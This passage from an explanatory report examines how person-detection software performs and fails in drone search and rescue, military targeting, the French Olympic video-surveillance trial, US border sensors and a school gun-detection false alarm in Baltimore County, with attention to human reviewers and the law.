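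A person lying still also cancels out, so a rescue program that rejected everything motionless would remove unconscious and badly injured people along with the rocks. It is safer to use movement to decide which finds to check first than to reject finds that don't move. Movement detection is better suited to following someone who is walking, which is what Jafari and colleagues designed their method to do.

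### Combining views along a flight path

Airborne optical sectioning works best when the person keeps still. A drone takes a series of thermal images along a line above a wood, and software combines them into one picture. For each point on the ground, the software uses the drone's position and a terrain map to find the pixels that show that point, then averages them. The ground and a motionless person on it appear in the same place in every aligned image and stay sharp, while the branches above appear in a different place each time and blur.

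Suppose branches hide a body in 21 of 30 views. Averaging the views keeps about 30% of the body's contrast with the ground. If the leaves formed an independent random pattern in each view, averaging would reduce that pattern by a factor of √30, to about 18% of its original strength. The real reduction is smaller because neighbouring images show many of the same branches.

The first large test took place in woods near Linz, Austria, where volunteers lay on the ground in random poses. *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2020) reports that a detector found 53 of 57 people in the combined images, with two false alarms (branches and a dog). Average precision was 92.2% for combined images and 24.8% for single images. Over an empty conifer wood, the best single-image detector wrongly detected an average of 18 people per image, while the detector for combined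 images detected none.

This comparison put single images at a disadvantage, because the detector's training images showed people in an open meadow and none half hidden by trees. For *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests*, Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2021) trained a detector on wooded scenes and tested it on four of the earlier flights. Average precision on single images was now 62%. The table gives recall and precision for different numbers of combined images, calculated from the published counts at a threshold of 10%.

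| Images combined | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 50% |
| 5 | 84% | 76% |
| 10 | 86% | 82% |
| About 28 | 92% | 82% |

Combining images reduced both errors, and most of the improvement came from the first five to ten images. A drone could therefore fly shorter lines when time is limited.

The researchers then ran the whole system on a drone in flight. On eight flights along fixed routes, it found 30 of 34 hidden people and gave one false alert. On nine more flights, the drone could change its own route. Whenever a find scored at least 5%, the drone flew a second line over the spot at right angles to the first and replaced the old score with the new one. On average, scores rose by about 15 percentage points for real people and fell by about 16 for false finds. The drone found all eight people on these flights and gave no false alerts. Without the second look, and with a threshold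 of 10%, it would have missed two people and given two false alerts.

The drone found 38 of 42 people with one false alert, the best results in any of these tests, but most of the people were near sites where the researchers had flown to collect training images. According to the published coordinates, all eight people on the self-directed flights were at sites within about 10 m of a training site, and the drone found all of them. On the fixed routes, it found 15 of 16 people near training sites and 15 of 18 in a wood more than 600 m from any of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance could also explain some of the perfect score on the self-directed flights, since eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true recall as low as 69%.

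Speed is a more serious limit. The drone photographed a strip 30 m wide while flying about 35 m above the ground at 1 m per second, which covers about 11 hectares an hour. At that rate, the 60 square kilometres of forest around Weitefeld would have taken more than 550 hours of flying, on batteries that last 15 to 20 minutes. Schedl and colleagues expect a faster camera connection to allow 4 to 10 m per second, which would cut the time to between 56 and 139 hours. Venkat and Anjali propose a fast colour survey to pick out areas for a slower pass of this kind, but they have not yet tested the combination. It would work only if the colour survey did not rule out the area where the person is.

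The method also does little to distinguish rocks from people, because it blurs only things above the ground and leaves a warm boulder as sharp as a body. The researchers flew only between October and April so that people would be warmer than their surroundings, but direct sunlight still produced hot spots on the trees and the ground. The method is promising for finding people hidden by branches, but these flights do not show how well it would work among hot rocks on a Tanzanian evening.

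### Cameras that record more colours

A hyperspectral camera can help when a person's clothes match the landscape. An ordinary camera records three broad bands of colour, while a hyperspectral camera records dozens or hundreds of narrow ones, often extending into the near infrared. Living leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly and many green fabrics do not, so a jacket that looks the same colour as moss may be easy to distinguish from it in the near infrared. Liu and colleagues designed their on-drone anomaly detector for this kind of camera.

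Extra bands do not automatically improve detection. In the Reed-Xiaoli method, the average anomaly score δ² over the background pixels equals the number of bands, so it is 3 for an ordinary camera and 100 for one with 100 bands. A band in which the jacket matches its surroundings raises this average without making the jacket stand out. Each narrow band also collects less light, so the images are noisier unless the pixels are larger or the drone flies more slowly.

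This kind of software treats rocks that cover a whole slope as background, so the columns of the Giant's Causeway would probably cause far fewer false alarms for it than they did for Yolocrowd. But a single pale boulder on a green hillside, or one covered in orange lichen, would score high because its colour is unusual. A fair test would fly both kinds of camera over volunteers in earth-toned clothes, on both kinds of slope, and compare recall at the same number of false alarms.

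### What highlighting does to a reviewer

When software highlights parts of an image, the reviewer spends less effort scanning and more on judging the highlighted objects. *Color anomaly detection and suggestion for wilderness search and rescue* (Morse, Thornton and Goodrich, 2012) tested software at Brigham Young University in Utah that highlighted unusually coloured objects in aerial search video. Although the detector was imperfect, reviewers found significantly more of the relevant objects with the highlighting, and their rate of false reports did not rise. They also said the task felt easier. However, they did worse on a second task done at the same time, which is a concern if a pilot is expected to both fly the drone and check alarms.

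*Unusual-Object Detection in Color Video for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Thornton, 2010), a master's thesis from the same university, reports the same pattern in a simulated search. It probably describes the same experiment, so the two publications should not count as separate confirmations.

The result is encouraging because the reviewers evidently dismissed most of the software's mistakes. But highlights can help reviewers find more objects overall while making them more likely to overlook those the software missed. In an invented example, a video shows 20 objects and the software highlights 15. Without highlights, a reviewer finds 10 of the 15 and 3 of the other 5. With highlights, the reviewer finds 14 of the 15 but only 1 of the other 5. The total rises from 13 to 15, while the chance of finding an object that the software missed falls from 60% to 20%.

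Experiments in other fields suggest that people can rely too heavily on a computer aid. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, these participants missed it more often than people who had no aid. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted their other instruments. The organisers of the German search had warned their volunteers against this kind of reliance.

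Experts are less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still sometimes do. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong.

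A searcher would probably not defer in this way to a box drawn round an obvious boulder. The risk is greater when the picture is too poor for the searcher to judge independently. Schedl and colleagues leave the final decision to the rescue team, but they note that errors in the drone's recorded position make the combined images hard for people to interpret. The reviewer may then have little to rely on except the software's score. The same difficulty affects any law that relies on human oversight to catch the software's errors.

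### Rare targets and too many alarms

Reviewers also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in simulated luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Most search images are at the difficult end of this range. In the Polish search, 3 of the 782 photographs (0.4%) showed the missing man. Among the software's hits, the share was still only 1 in 81 (1.2%). The luggage experiment does not give a miss rate for drone images, because a person in a clear photograph may be easier to recognise than a tool in a crowded bag. But the effect could be large. If software marks 90% of people and reviewers wrongly dismiss 30% of those, the software and reviewers together find only 63%.

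Live video adds time pressure. If checking an alarm takes five seconds, one reviewer can handle at most 12 a minute. Venkat and Anjali's two-model system made 0.64 false detections per image, which comes to about 77 a minute at two images per second. Checking them all would take more than six people for each drone. The same boulder can cause an alarm in many successive images, so software that merged repeats would reduce the load, but Venkat and Anjali did not measure by how much. At five seconds each, the 720 false locks an hour in Jafari and colleagues' test would keep one reviewer fully occupied.

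An overloaded team can raise the alarm threshold, spend less time on each alarm or let the queue grow. The first two lead to more misses, and the delay from a longer queue can be just as dangerous for someone injured or cold. Review works better when there are few alarms and the pictures are clear, as in the Polish search, or when the reviewer can get new evidence, as the Australian drone operator did.

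Airports partly address the problem of rare targets by sometimes inserting an artificial image of a weapon into an X-ray of real luggage, then telling the screener that it was a test. A search team could mix photographs of volunteers on similar ground into the alarms and reveal each one as soon as the reviewer had judged it. Reviewers would then see people more often, and the team could measure how often they missed them. If reviewers dismissed 6 of 20 volunteers, the team would know that a dismissed alarm was weak evidence that nobody was there.

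Somebody has to look at the images without boxes, preferably before seeing what the software marked, because test photographs placed among the alarms cannot show whom the detector missed. At a minute per image, the 782 photographs from Poland would take one person 13 hours, or four people a little over three. The 18,759 images from Japan would take more than 300 hours, so a team of four would have to choose the areas where people were most likely to be and leave the rest unviewed.

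## Military use: recognition errors, human misreading and the law of targeting

Armed forces also collect far more drone video than people can watch. In April 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven to develop software that picks out people, vehicles and other objects in this footage. The programme grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video with satellite images and other intelligence. US forces used the system in the 2026 war with Iran. Armed forces publish very little about how often such software is wrong. Most of the public figures on Maven come from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who published a book about it in 2026. Reviews and interviews repeat her findings without independently confirming them.

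### Project Maven's errors

Maven's early models were trained partly on wedding pictures and could recognise a bridal veil or the tiers of a cake. On drone video they mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus, as Manson recounts in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). No public account mentions Maven marking a rock as a person, but marking a tree as a person is the same kind of error.

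The first users, special operations troops in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it, and during one raid it marked a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. A search team could work with that precision, but a soldier who acts on a false alarm may kill someone.

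Failing to notice a person can also lead to a death. As US forces prepared a drone strike, an analyst took about 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view, and the crew called off the strike just in time. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it marked the man in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book. This shows an advantage in speed, but only in one replayed video. The published accounts do not give the number of objects the software mistook for people in that video, or how often it missed someone an analyst had seen.

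The software did much worse in unfamiliar places. The table combines figures from that review, Manson's interview with The Wire China, and Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026.

| Conditions | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 70% |
| Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% |
| 2024 figures, overall | About 60% (human analysts: 84%) |
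| 2024 figures, bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% |

In the Philippines, people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off. The software's scores recovered after companies retrained the models on new satellite images, so gaps in the training data probably caused much of the drop.

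The comparison with human analysts has limited value. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* attributes the 84% to analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It is unclear whether they saw the same images as the software, how long they had, or whether "success" means precision or recall. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had no human baseline and struggled to tell whether its algorithms were better or worse than people. The figures also cover objects in general, and models have changed since 2024.

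Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten false detections per square kilometre. If an area of 100 square kilometres contained 20 tanks and the software found them all, it would also make 1,000 false detections, so fewer than 2% of its detections would be correct. The real share could be very different, because the number of real targets and the detection threshold are not public.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned from images of a single surface-to-surface missile seen at a slant. Testers then gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was about 90%. Air Force Times later described this as a result "in real conditions", but Simpson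 was talking about a test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and he did not say how many images were used. His account illustrates how a program's confidence can stay high when the viewpoint changes, but it does not show how current systems recognise people.

### Drones that home in on targets in Ukraine

Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, which gives armies a strong reason to let the drone finish an attack alone. In some designs, an operator chooses the target and the software only steers the drone to it. The software can then lose the target and lock on to something else. If the software also chooses the target, it can choose the wrong one.

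The only public error figure for these drones in Ukraine is a manufacturer's claim. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are concealed. He seems to mean that the software misses most real targets. He gave no figure for false alarms, so it is unknown how often the software locks on to a civilian car, a wreck or a rock. He and the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to the newspaper said that an operator orders every strike, to protect civilians, but the newspaper reports no independent check of this at the front.

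It is also unclear how often drones already attack without such an order. Activists believe this has happened in a few instances but is not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law that protects people in war, describes such weapons as "already a reality" in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. Yet in August 2026 its president and the UN Secretary-General warned only that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Both statements can be true if the weapons used so far mostly select objects such as vehicles.

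In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson reports that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones meant to find and attack targets on their own. Models trained on a huge collection of images of Chinese ships sometimes recognised a destroyer. Some of her sources would tolerate more errors at sea than in a city, because civilian vessels would have had time to leave a war zone. If almost everything in view is hostile, most detections will be right, but the detector cannot show that the civilians have left.

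### How people misread drone video

People have also misread drone video. In *Above the law*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, Krebs (2023) examines four attacks in which US or Israeli forces killed civilians after people, rather than software, identified the targets. The forces later blamed the mistakes at least partly on aerial images.

One of these strikes took place in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a deadly attack on the airport. US intelligence had warned that the local branch of Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle in another attack. Analysts saw a white Corolla drive to a compound they linked to the group, and three or four drones then tracked the car for about eight hours. The driver made many stops, and the analysts judged his route evasive. Men carefully loaded heavy objects, which the analysts took for explosives. A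 motorcycle appeared nearby. When the car entered a courtyard and someone shut the gate, the analysts concluded that the attackers were probably assembling there, and US forces fired.

The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an engineer for an aid organisation and had been loading water containers. Trees and an overhang hid part of the courtyard, and one analyst noticed movement from the house too late to react. After commanders had approved the strike, a new report indicated that the attackers would wait until the next day. That removed the urgency, but the crews did not want to lose sight of the car. The military investigation found no violation of the law and blamed "execution errors" and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief.

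The analysts' many observations from eight hours of video were weak evidence of a bomb, because an aid worker also makes stops, picks up colleagues and carries heavy containers. Suppose that one white Corolla in 1,000 held a bomb, and that each of four such signs was twice as likely with a bomber as with any other driver. If the signs were independent, all four would raise the probability of a bomb to only about 1.6%. Analysts who already believed they were following the bomber could easily have treated each sign as further proof.

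Krebs argues that aerial images mislead partly because of what they leave out. Infrared cameras do not record colour, so the crew of a US gunship could not see the flag and markings on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015. The crew attacked the hospital, killing 42 people. In Gaza in 2009, Israeli forces mistook firewood in a grainy drone image for rocket-propelled grenades. They shelled the men carrying it and the house behind them, where about 100 members of one family were sheltering, killing 21 people.

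Viewers fill gaps in what they can see with what they expect to see. On a Gaza beach in 2014, Israeli drone operators were expecting Hamas fighters and mistook a group of boys for them. Missiles killed four boys aged 10 and 11. Journalists' photographs from the ground clearly showed children.

Video can also draw attention away from better information. Before the 2009 shelling, Israeli soldiers had themselves ordered the family into the house, and Krebs believes this was overlooked because of the drone image. She cites an experiment by McGuirl, Sarter and Woods in which nearly all the participants with an aerial video feed missed important changes that appeared only in other sources. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on computer aids, makes people even less likely to check those sources.

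Krebs does not claim that crews would decide better without video, and she acknowledges that four known errors cannot show how common such errors are. Her explanations vary in strength. The sensor used in Kunduz was physically unable to show colour, but her claim that the view from above dehumanises people is much harder to test. Part of her evidence for it is a commander's remark that an area was "swarming with insurgents". The armed forces may also have found a misread image a convenient explanation, because it implies an honest mistake.

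### Whether software would make fewer errors

Some of Maven's builders think software would have prevented such deaths. One claimed that the ten people killed in Kabul would still be alive if resistance at Google had not delayed Maven. Google left the programme after its employees protested. Another builder told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", Kraus reports. Software does not get tired, and the shepherd's case supports the narrower claim that it can detect a person sooner.

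The claim about Kabul is less convincing. A detector might have marked the children if a camera had a clear view of them, and a warning could have stopped the strike. But the analysts already knew they were looking at people, and their main mistake was about who the men were and what they were carrying. On the beach in Gaza, a detector could have marked every boy as a person without correcting the operators' belief that they were fighters.

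Sceptics respond that software fails in ways its users don't expect. *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026), from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, accepts that algorithms can exceed people in scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy". A soldier who can recognise a man in a desert can usually recognise one in a jungle, whereas Maven's success rate fell from 70% to 30%.

The errors also repeat across every copy of the software. Suppose 100 crews and 100 copies of one program each misidentify 5% of scenes. If all the crews judged the same difficult scene independently, some would probably get it right and could object, whereas the 100 copies would all give the same answer. Human errors are not fully independent either, because crews who hear the same briefing share expectations. Engineers can correct a shared software error in every copy at once, as they did for Ukraine,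 but they usually have to discover it first, which in a war may not happen until after a strike.

Even a lower error rate could lead to more deaths. If software halved the errors per strike while commanders tripled the number of strikes, mistaken strikes would rise by half. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. An official told Manson that US forces could now find and hit 5,000 a day, or one every 17 seconds. Many people can check targets at the same time, but one officer described approving the software's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Reviewers working at that pace are unlikely to catch many errors.

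A fair comparison of crews and software would give both the same recordings, mostly of ordinary civilian life, in which investigators on the ground had already established who everyone was. Some of the crews should be at the end of a long shift, and the software should run at its operational threshold on terrain absent from its training. The testers should count civilians mistaken for fighters separately from civilians whom nobody noticed. They should also test crews working with the software, since armies mostly use it that way. If the true error rates were 1% and 2%, each side would have to judge about 2,300 scenes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing several crews and several separately trained models would show how often members of each group fail on the same scene.

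Such a test would not reproduce the pressure of a real operation, so armed forces would also have to investigate strikes afterwards and publish the results. The United States has been reducing its capacity to do this. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that the Defense Secretary cut the staff of the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection by about 90% and the team that assesses civilian casualties in the Middle East from ten people to one.

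### What the law requires before an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, sets no minimum accuracy for crews or software. Under the principle of distinction, attackers may target only fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives such as ammunition stores. They must take all feasible precautions to verify the target and spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

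Detecting a person does not establish that the person is a lawful target. The person may be a farmer, a medic, or a fighter who is surrendering or badly wounded, and the law protects all of them. Under the US military's Law of War Manual, which Krebs quotes, being a man of military age is not enough to make someone a target. A 99% score for "person" is no evidence that the person is a fighter. A detector that labelled people as "armed" would come closer to the legal question, but it could confuse firewood with grenades, as the Israeli forces did. A favourable balance of harms also cannot make it lawful to attack a civilian.

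The same problem arises with buildings. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The public evidence points to outdated records, because the building had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Even perfect image recognition might have identified the building without revealing that it was now a school. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public maps will catch such errors. A false alarm from this use of AI would only cause a delay.

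The law does not settle how much doubt about a target makes an attack unlawful. Krebs notes that lawyers generally accept an attack based on a "reasonable belief" that the target is legitimate, and that the US manual permits attacks despite some doubt. Because the law judges attackers by the information they had, a poor view can excuse a mistake. Israel's Attorney General accepted that an observer on the ground could easily see that the boys on the beach were children, but judged the attack by what the aerial images showed. Krebs objects that the forces had chosen as their main precaution an aerial view, which could not distinguish children from adults. The same objection would apply to a commander who relied on a detector known to fail in snow.

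Better technology may also create new duties. Krebs cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt's argument that armed forces may bear different burdens of care depending on the technology they have. If software could reliably find civilians whom crews overlook, an army that had it might be obliged to use it.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, adds rules for weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. It does not require a person to approve each strike, and it sets no maximum error rate. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected count as semi-autonomous and generally do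 not need the senior review. An American drone that worked as Matviyuk describes would probably count as semi-autonomous.

### The 2026 UN talks

Countries have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Decisions require consensus, and the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported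 or were open to one.

The delegates instead gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument, but left open whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the ICRC want the eventual rules to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would require agreement on how to test them and how far performance may fall on new terrain before a weapon counts as unpredictable. A ban on weapons that target people would apply however accurate the software was, but it would not cover weapons designed to attack vehicles,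 whose software could still mistake a family's car for a military one.

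## Police, border and public-space surveillance

A surveillance camera monitors the same place all day, so an error that is very rare in single images can still happen daily. If software checks one image a second from each of 7,000 cameras and raises a false alarm once in a million images, it will produce about 600 false alarms a day. Missed detections are harder to notice than in a search, because usually nobody is looking for a particular person. Most of these systems use fixed cameras or ground sensors rather than drones, but they must also distinguish people from animals, branches and luggage.

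### The French Olympic trial

In May 2023 France passed a law allowing a trial of software that analyses live video at large sports and cultural events. The software checked the video for predefined events, such as a person on railway tracks or an unattended bag, and alerted an operator. It did not identify anyone. Such software appeals to the national railway, SNCF, because it has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

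The best official figures are in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), by the Comité d'évaluation, the committee set up by law to assess the trial. The table shows the alerts counted by the Paris police, the Paris transport operator RATP and SNCF.

| Operator and period | Type of alert | Alerts | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | Dense crowd | 401 | 42 | 10% |
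| | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| | Sudden crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| | Dense crowd | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| SNCF, whole trial | Intrusion | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% |

Many of the true alerts were useless. A maintenance worker on the tracks counts as a true intrusion, because the software detected what it was set to detect. During the Olympics, RATP recorded 1,569 true alerts and considered 14 of them operationally relevant. SNCF had 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Games, of which 168 were false, mostly because of station furniture. Another 81 were correct detections of cleaning equipment, which left 21 alerts worth checking.

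SNCF also stated that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were true, which does not fit its own totals. That share would require at least 685 true intrusion alerts during the Games, but SNCF counted only 660 over the whole trial. At most 78% of the Olympic alerts can have been true.

Cannes used different software and had far more trouble. At its film festival, the system raised 37,194 alarms. Officers dealt with 25,639, and none of those required anyone to go and look. If the system ran continuously for all 12 days of the festival, it raised about two alarms a minute for the one officer on duty. The city later raised the alarm threshold and chose cameras mounted lower, and officers found the alerts more manageable.

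Some of the false alarms resemble those of search drones. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site outside Paris, the software mistook branches moving in the wind, animals and insects for intruders. In Cannes it mistook a pavement for a fallen person. The Paris police also tried to detect fallen people, but dropped the idea before the Games because the software confused a person with any object of similar size.

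The software sometimes made the reverse error, classifying people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. It also overlooked bag owners who were seated or wore clothes that matched the floor or wall, and then reported their bags as abandoned. The committee considered the confusion of people with objects more serious than the confusion with furniture, but gave no count of either error.

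The operators rarely measured how many events the software missed. Doing so would have required people to watch the same video in full, or staff to stage intrusions and leave bags behind, as the committee had wanted. In the one check the committee obtained, the police confirmed that the two police patrols the software had detected inside a restricted area at Vaires-sur-Marne were the only ones to enter it that day. Two patrols are far too few to estimate recall.

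A system can also produce few false alarms while missing real events. SNCF reported 100% precision for dense crowds during the Olympics, based on five alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that its system raised no such alerts during the Games, and therefore no false ones.

The trial led to very few interventions. The Paris police made one, SNCF made seven, and Cannes sent officers to a funfair, where the suspected weapon was a blunt sword won as a prize. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, notes that the committee and members of parliament did not credit the software with contributing significantly to the security of the Games. This is weak evidence against the technology, because police and volunteers were already almost everywhere. The software was more useful in large, empty areas and in places where a patrol could respond quickly.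 RATP halved its response time after an alert.

The French Senate concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. A National Assembly report discusses another trial for the 2030 Winter Games. Unless that trial includes staged events, operators could again be left not knowing how many events the software should have found.

### Sensors and towers at the US border

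The US Border Patrol has had a similar problem for decades, though with much less published data. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2005) examined the ground sensors along the borders, which respond to vibration or magnetic fields. The sensors could not distinguish people crossing illegally from animals, seismic activity or weather, so agents often drove out and found nothing.

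About 90% of responses to sensor alerts were false alarms, according to Nextgov's *IG* (2005). In some of these cases, agents found people going about lawful activities, so the 90% is not the rate at which the sensors mistook other things for people. The same audit attributed 57% of apprehensions on the southwest border to remote cameras and less than 1% to sensors. The cameras had no detection software, so the detections were made by people watching the screens.

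The US government has spent nearly $6 billion on border surveillance towers over two decades, according to TechRadar's *US border surveillance towers face significant operational failures*. Newer towers use software to pick out people and vehicles. HSToday reports that senior agents value them partly because they alert agents in the field directly rather than through a command centre. This saves time, but it also removes a chance for someone to recognise a false alarm, such as a cow, and cancel it.

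There is little evidence on how often that happens. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2021) found the border agency "not well-equipped to assess its technology effectiveness". Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), have urged the Border Patrol more than once to consider developing performance metrics for its technology, according to Reason (2024). The border agency does not appear to publish how often its towers mistake animals or bushes for people, or how many people they miss.

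Misses can also have causes that better recognition would not fix. FedScoop reports that the GAO found some sensors were not built for cold weather, and that officials said agents get no data from them while the ground near the northern border is frozen. An agent who does not know this could take the lack of data to mean that nobody is crossing. The Border Patrol could measure misses by having agents walk past sensors and towers at recorded times, day and night and in every season. Burke and colleagues used much the same method with students in Tanzania.

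### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

In an unusually well-documented false alarm in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, a school security system mistook something in a teenager's hand for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The system, which used a fixed camera, detected the person correctly but misidentified the object he was holding.

The system, made by Omnilert, searches video from the county's school cameras for objects that look like firearms. Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice and had been eating crisps. The software gave a 90% probability that he had a gun, according to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Omnilert staff reviewed the alert and passed it on at 7:04 p.m.

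By 7:06 p.m., three more people had reviewed the alert: the school system's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers and a police department official who works with the schools, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). They saw no threat and cancelled the alert. Under the school system's rules, no further action should have followed.

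But the software had sent the alert to 15 people, some of them only for information. One was the school's principal, who opened the video on a phone and enlarged the image. The state's inspector general for education later found that enlarging the image on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message, The Baltimore Banner reports. At 7:17 p.m. the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon and arrived at 7:23 p.m., 17 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled the alert.

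Officers pointed guns at Allen, who told a local television station that he wondered whether he was about to die, according to ABC 17 News. The lawsuit alleges that they also ordered his friends to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

The inspector general found that the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand triggered the alert, together with a reflective object that extended slightly beyond his fingers. The popular account, in which the software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, is therefore only roughly right. A company spokesperson attributed the error to the lighting on the bag. The gun detector in Cannes also raised false alarms, over outstretched arms and a person scratching his nose.

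False alarms were routine in Baltimore County. Matthews reports that Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the software's flags, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one flag in 2,500 required a call. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but this is an overstatement because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, because guns are so rare in school video, a score of 90% did not mean a 90% chance that police were needed.

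The inspector general found no racial bias in the software because it responds to objects and not to race. This reasoning is incomplete, because a detector that receives no information about race can still make more errors with some skin tones or in some lighting. Only a comparison of false-alarm rates would reveal this. Allen is Black, and his grandfather asks whether the principal would have reported the alert if the teenagers had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

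Human reviewers recognised the mistake within two minutes. The failure came afterwards, when the original alert stayed on 15 people's phones, looking as urgent as before. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone use the same app. Another simple precaution would be to stamp "cancelled" across the image, so that anyone who enlarged it would see the word.

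Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want a court to bar such systems from the county's schools until the county has adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed.

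The company faces a second lawsuit over the opposite error. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. An injured student alleges that Omnilert's software was running but did not detect the handgun before he fired, and that the company had not properly disclosed how distance, lighting and camera position limit it. No court has ruled on this. If the allegation is true, raising the threshold to prevent false alerts like the one involving Allen could make the software miss more guns, whereas a better way to cancel alerts would not.

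### Drones sent ahead of ambulances

Some US emergency services send a drone to the scene at the same time as the ambulance, fire engine or police car. The drone often arrives first and shows the crew what to expect. Slagel, Lehman and colleagues explain in *Ongoing Work* that a pilot currently flies the drone, maps the scene by hand and sends text messages to the crew through the dispatcher. They describe this process as slow and open to mistakes under stress. Software could do part of this work, but an error would reach people who are about to decide how many ambulances to send.

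NASA's Aerial AId project, which ran through 2025, looked for ways to catch such errors during the flight. First responders had told the researchers that they most need to know the number of patients, which differs from the number of people in the video because some are bystanders. The researchers therefore trained software to recognise posture. It would draw a green box around a person who is walking, a yellow one around a person sitting or kneeling, and a red one around a person lying down. Posture is only a rough guide, since a drone camera cannot measure a pulse and a badly injured person may still be standing.

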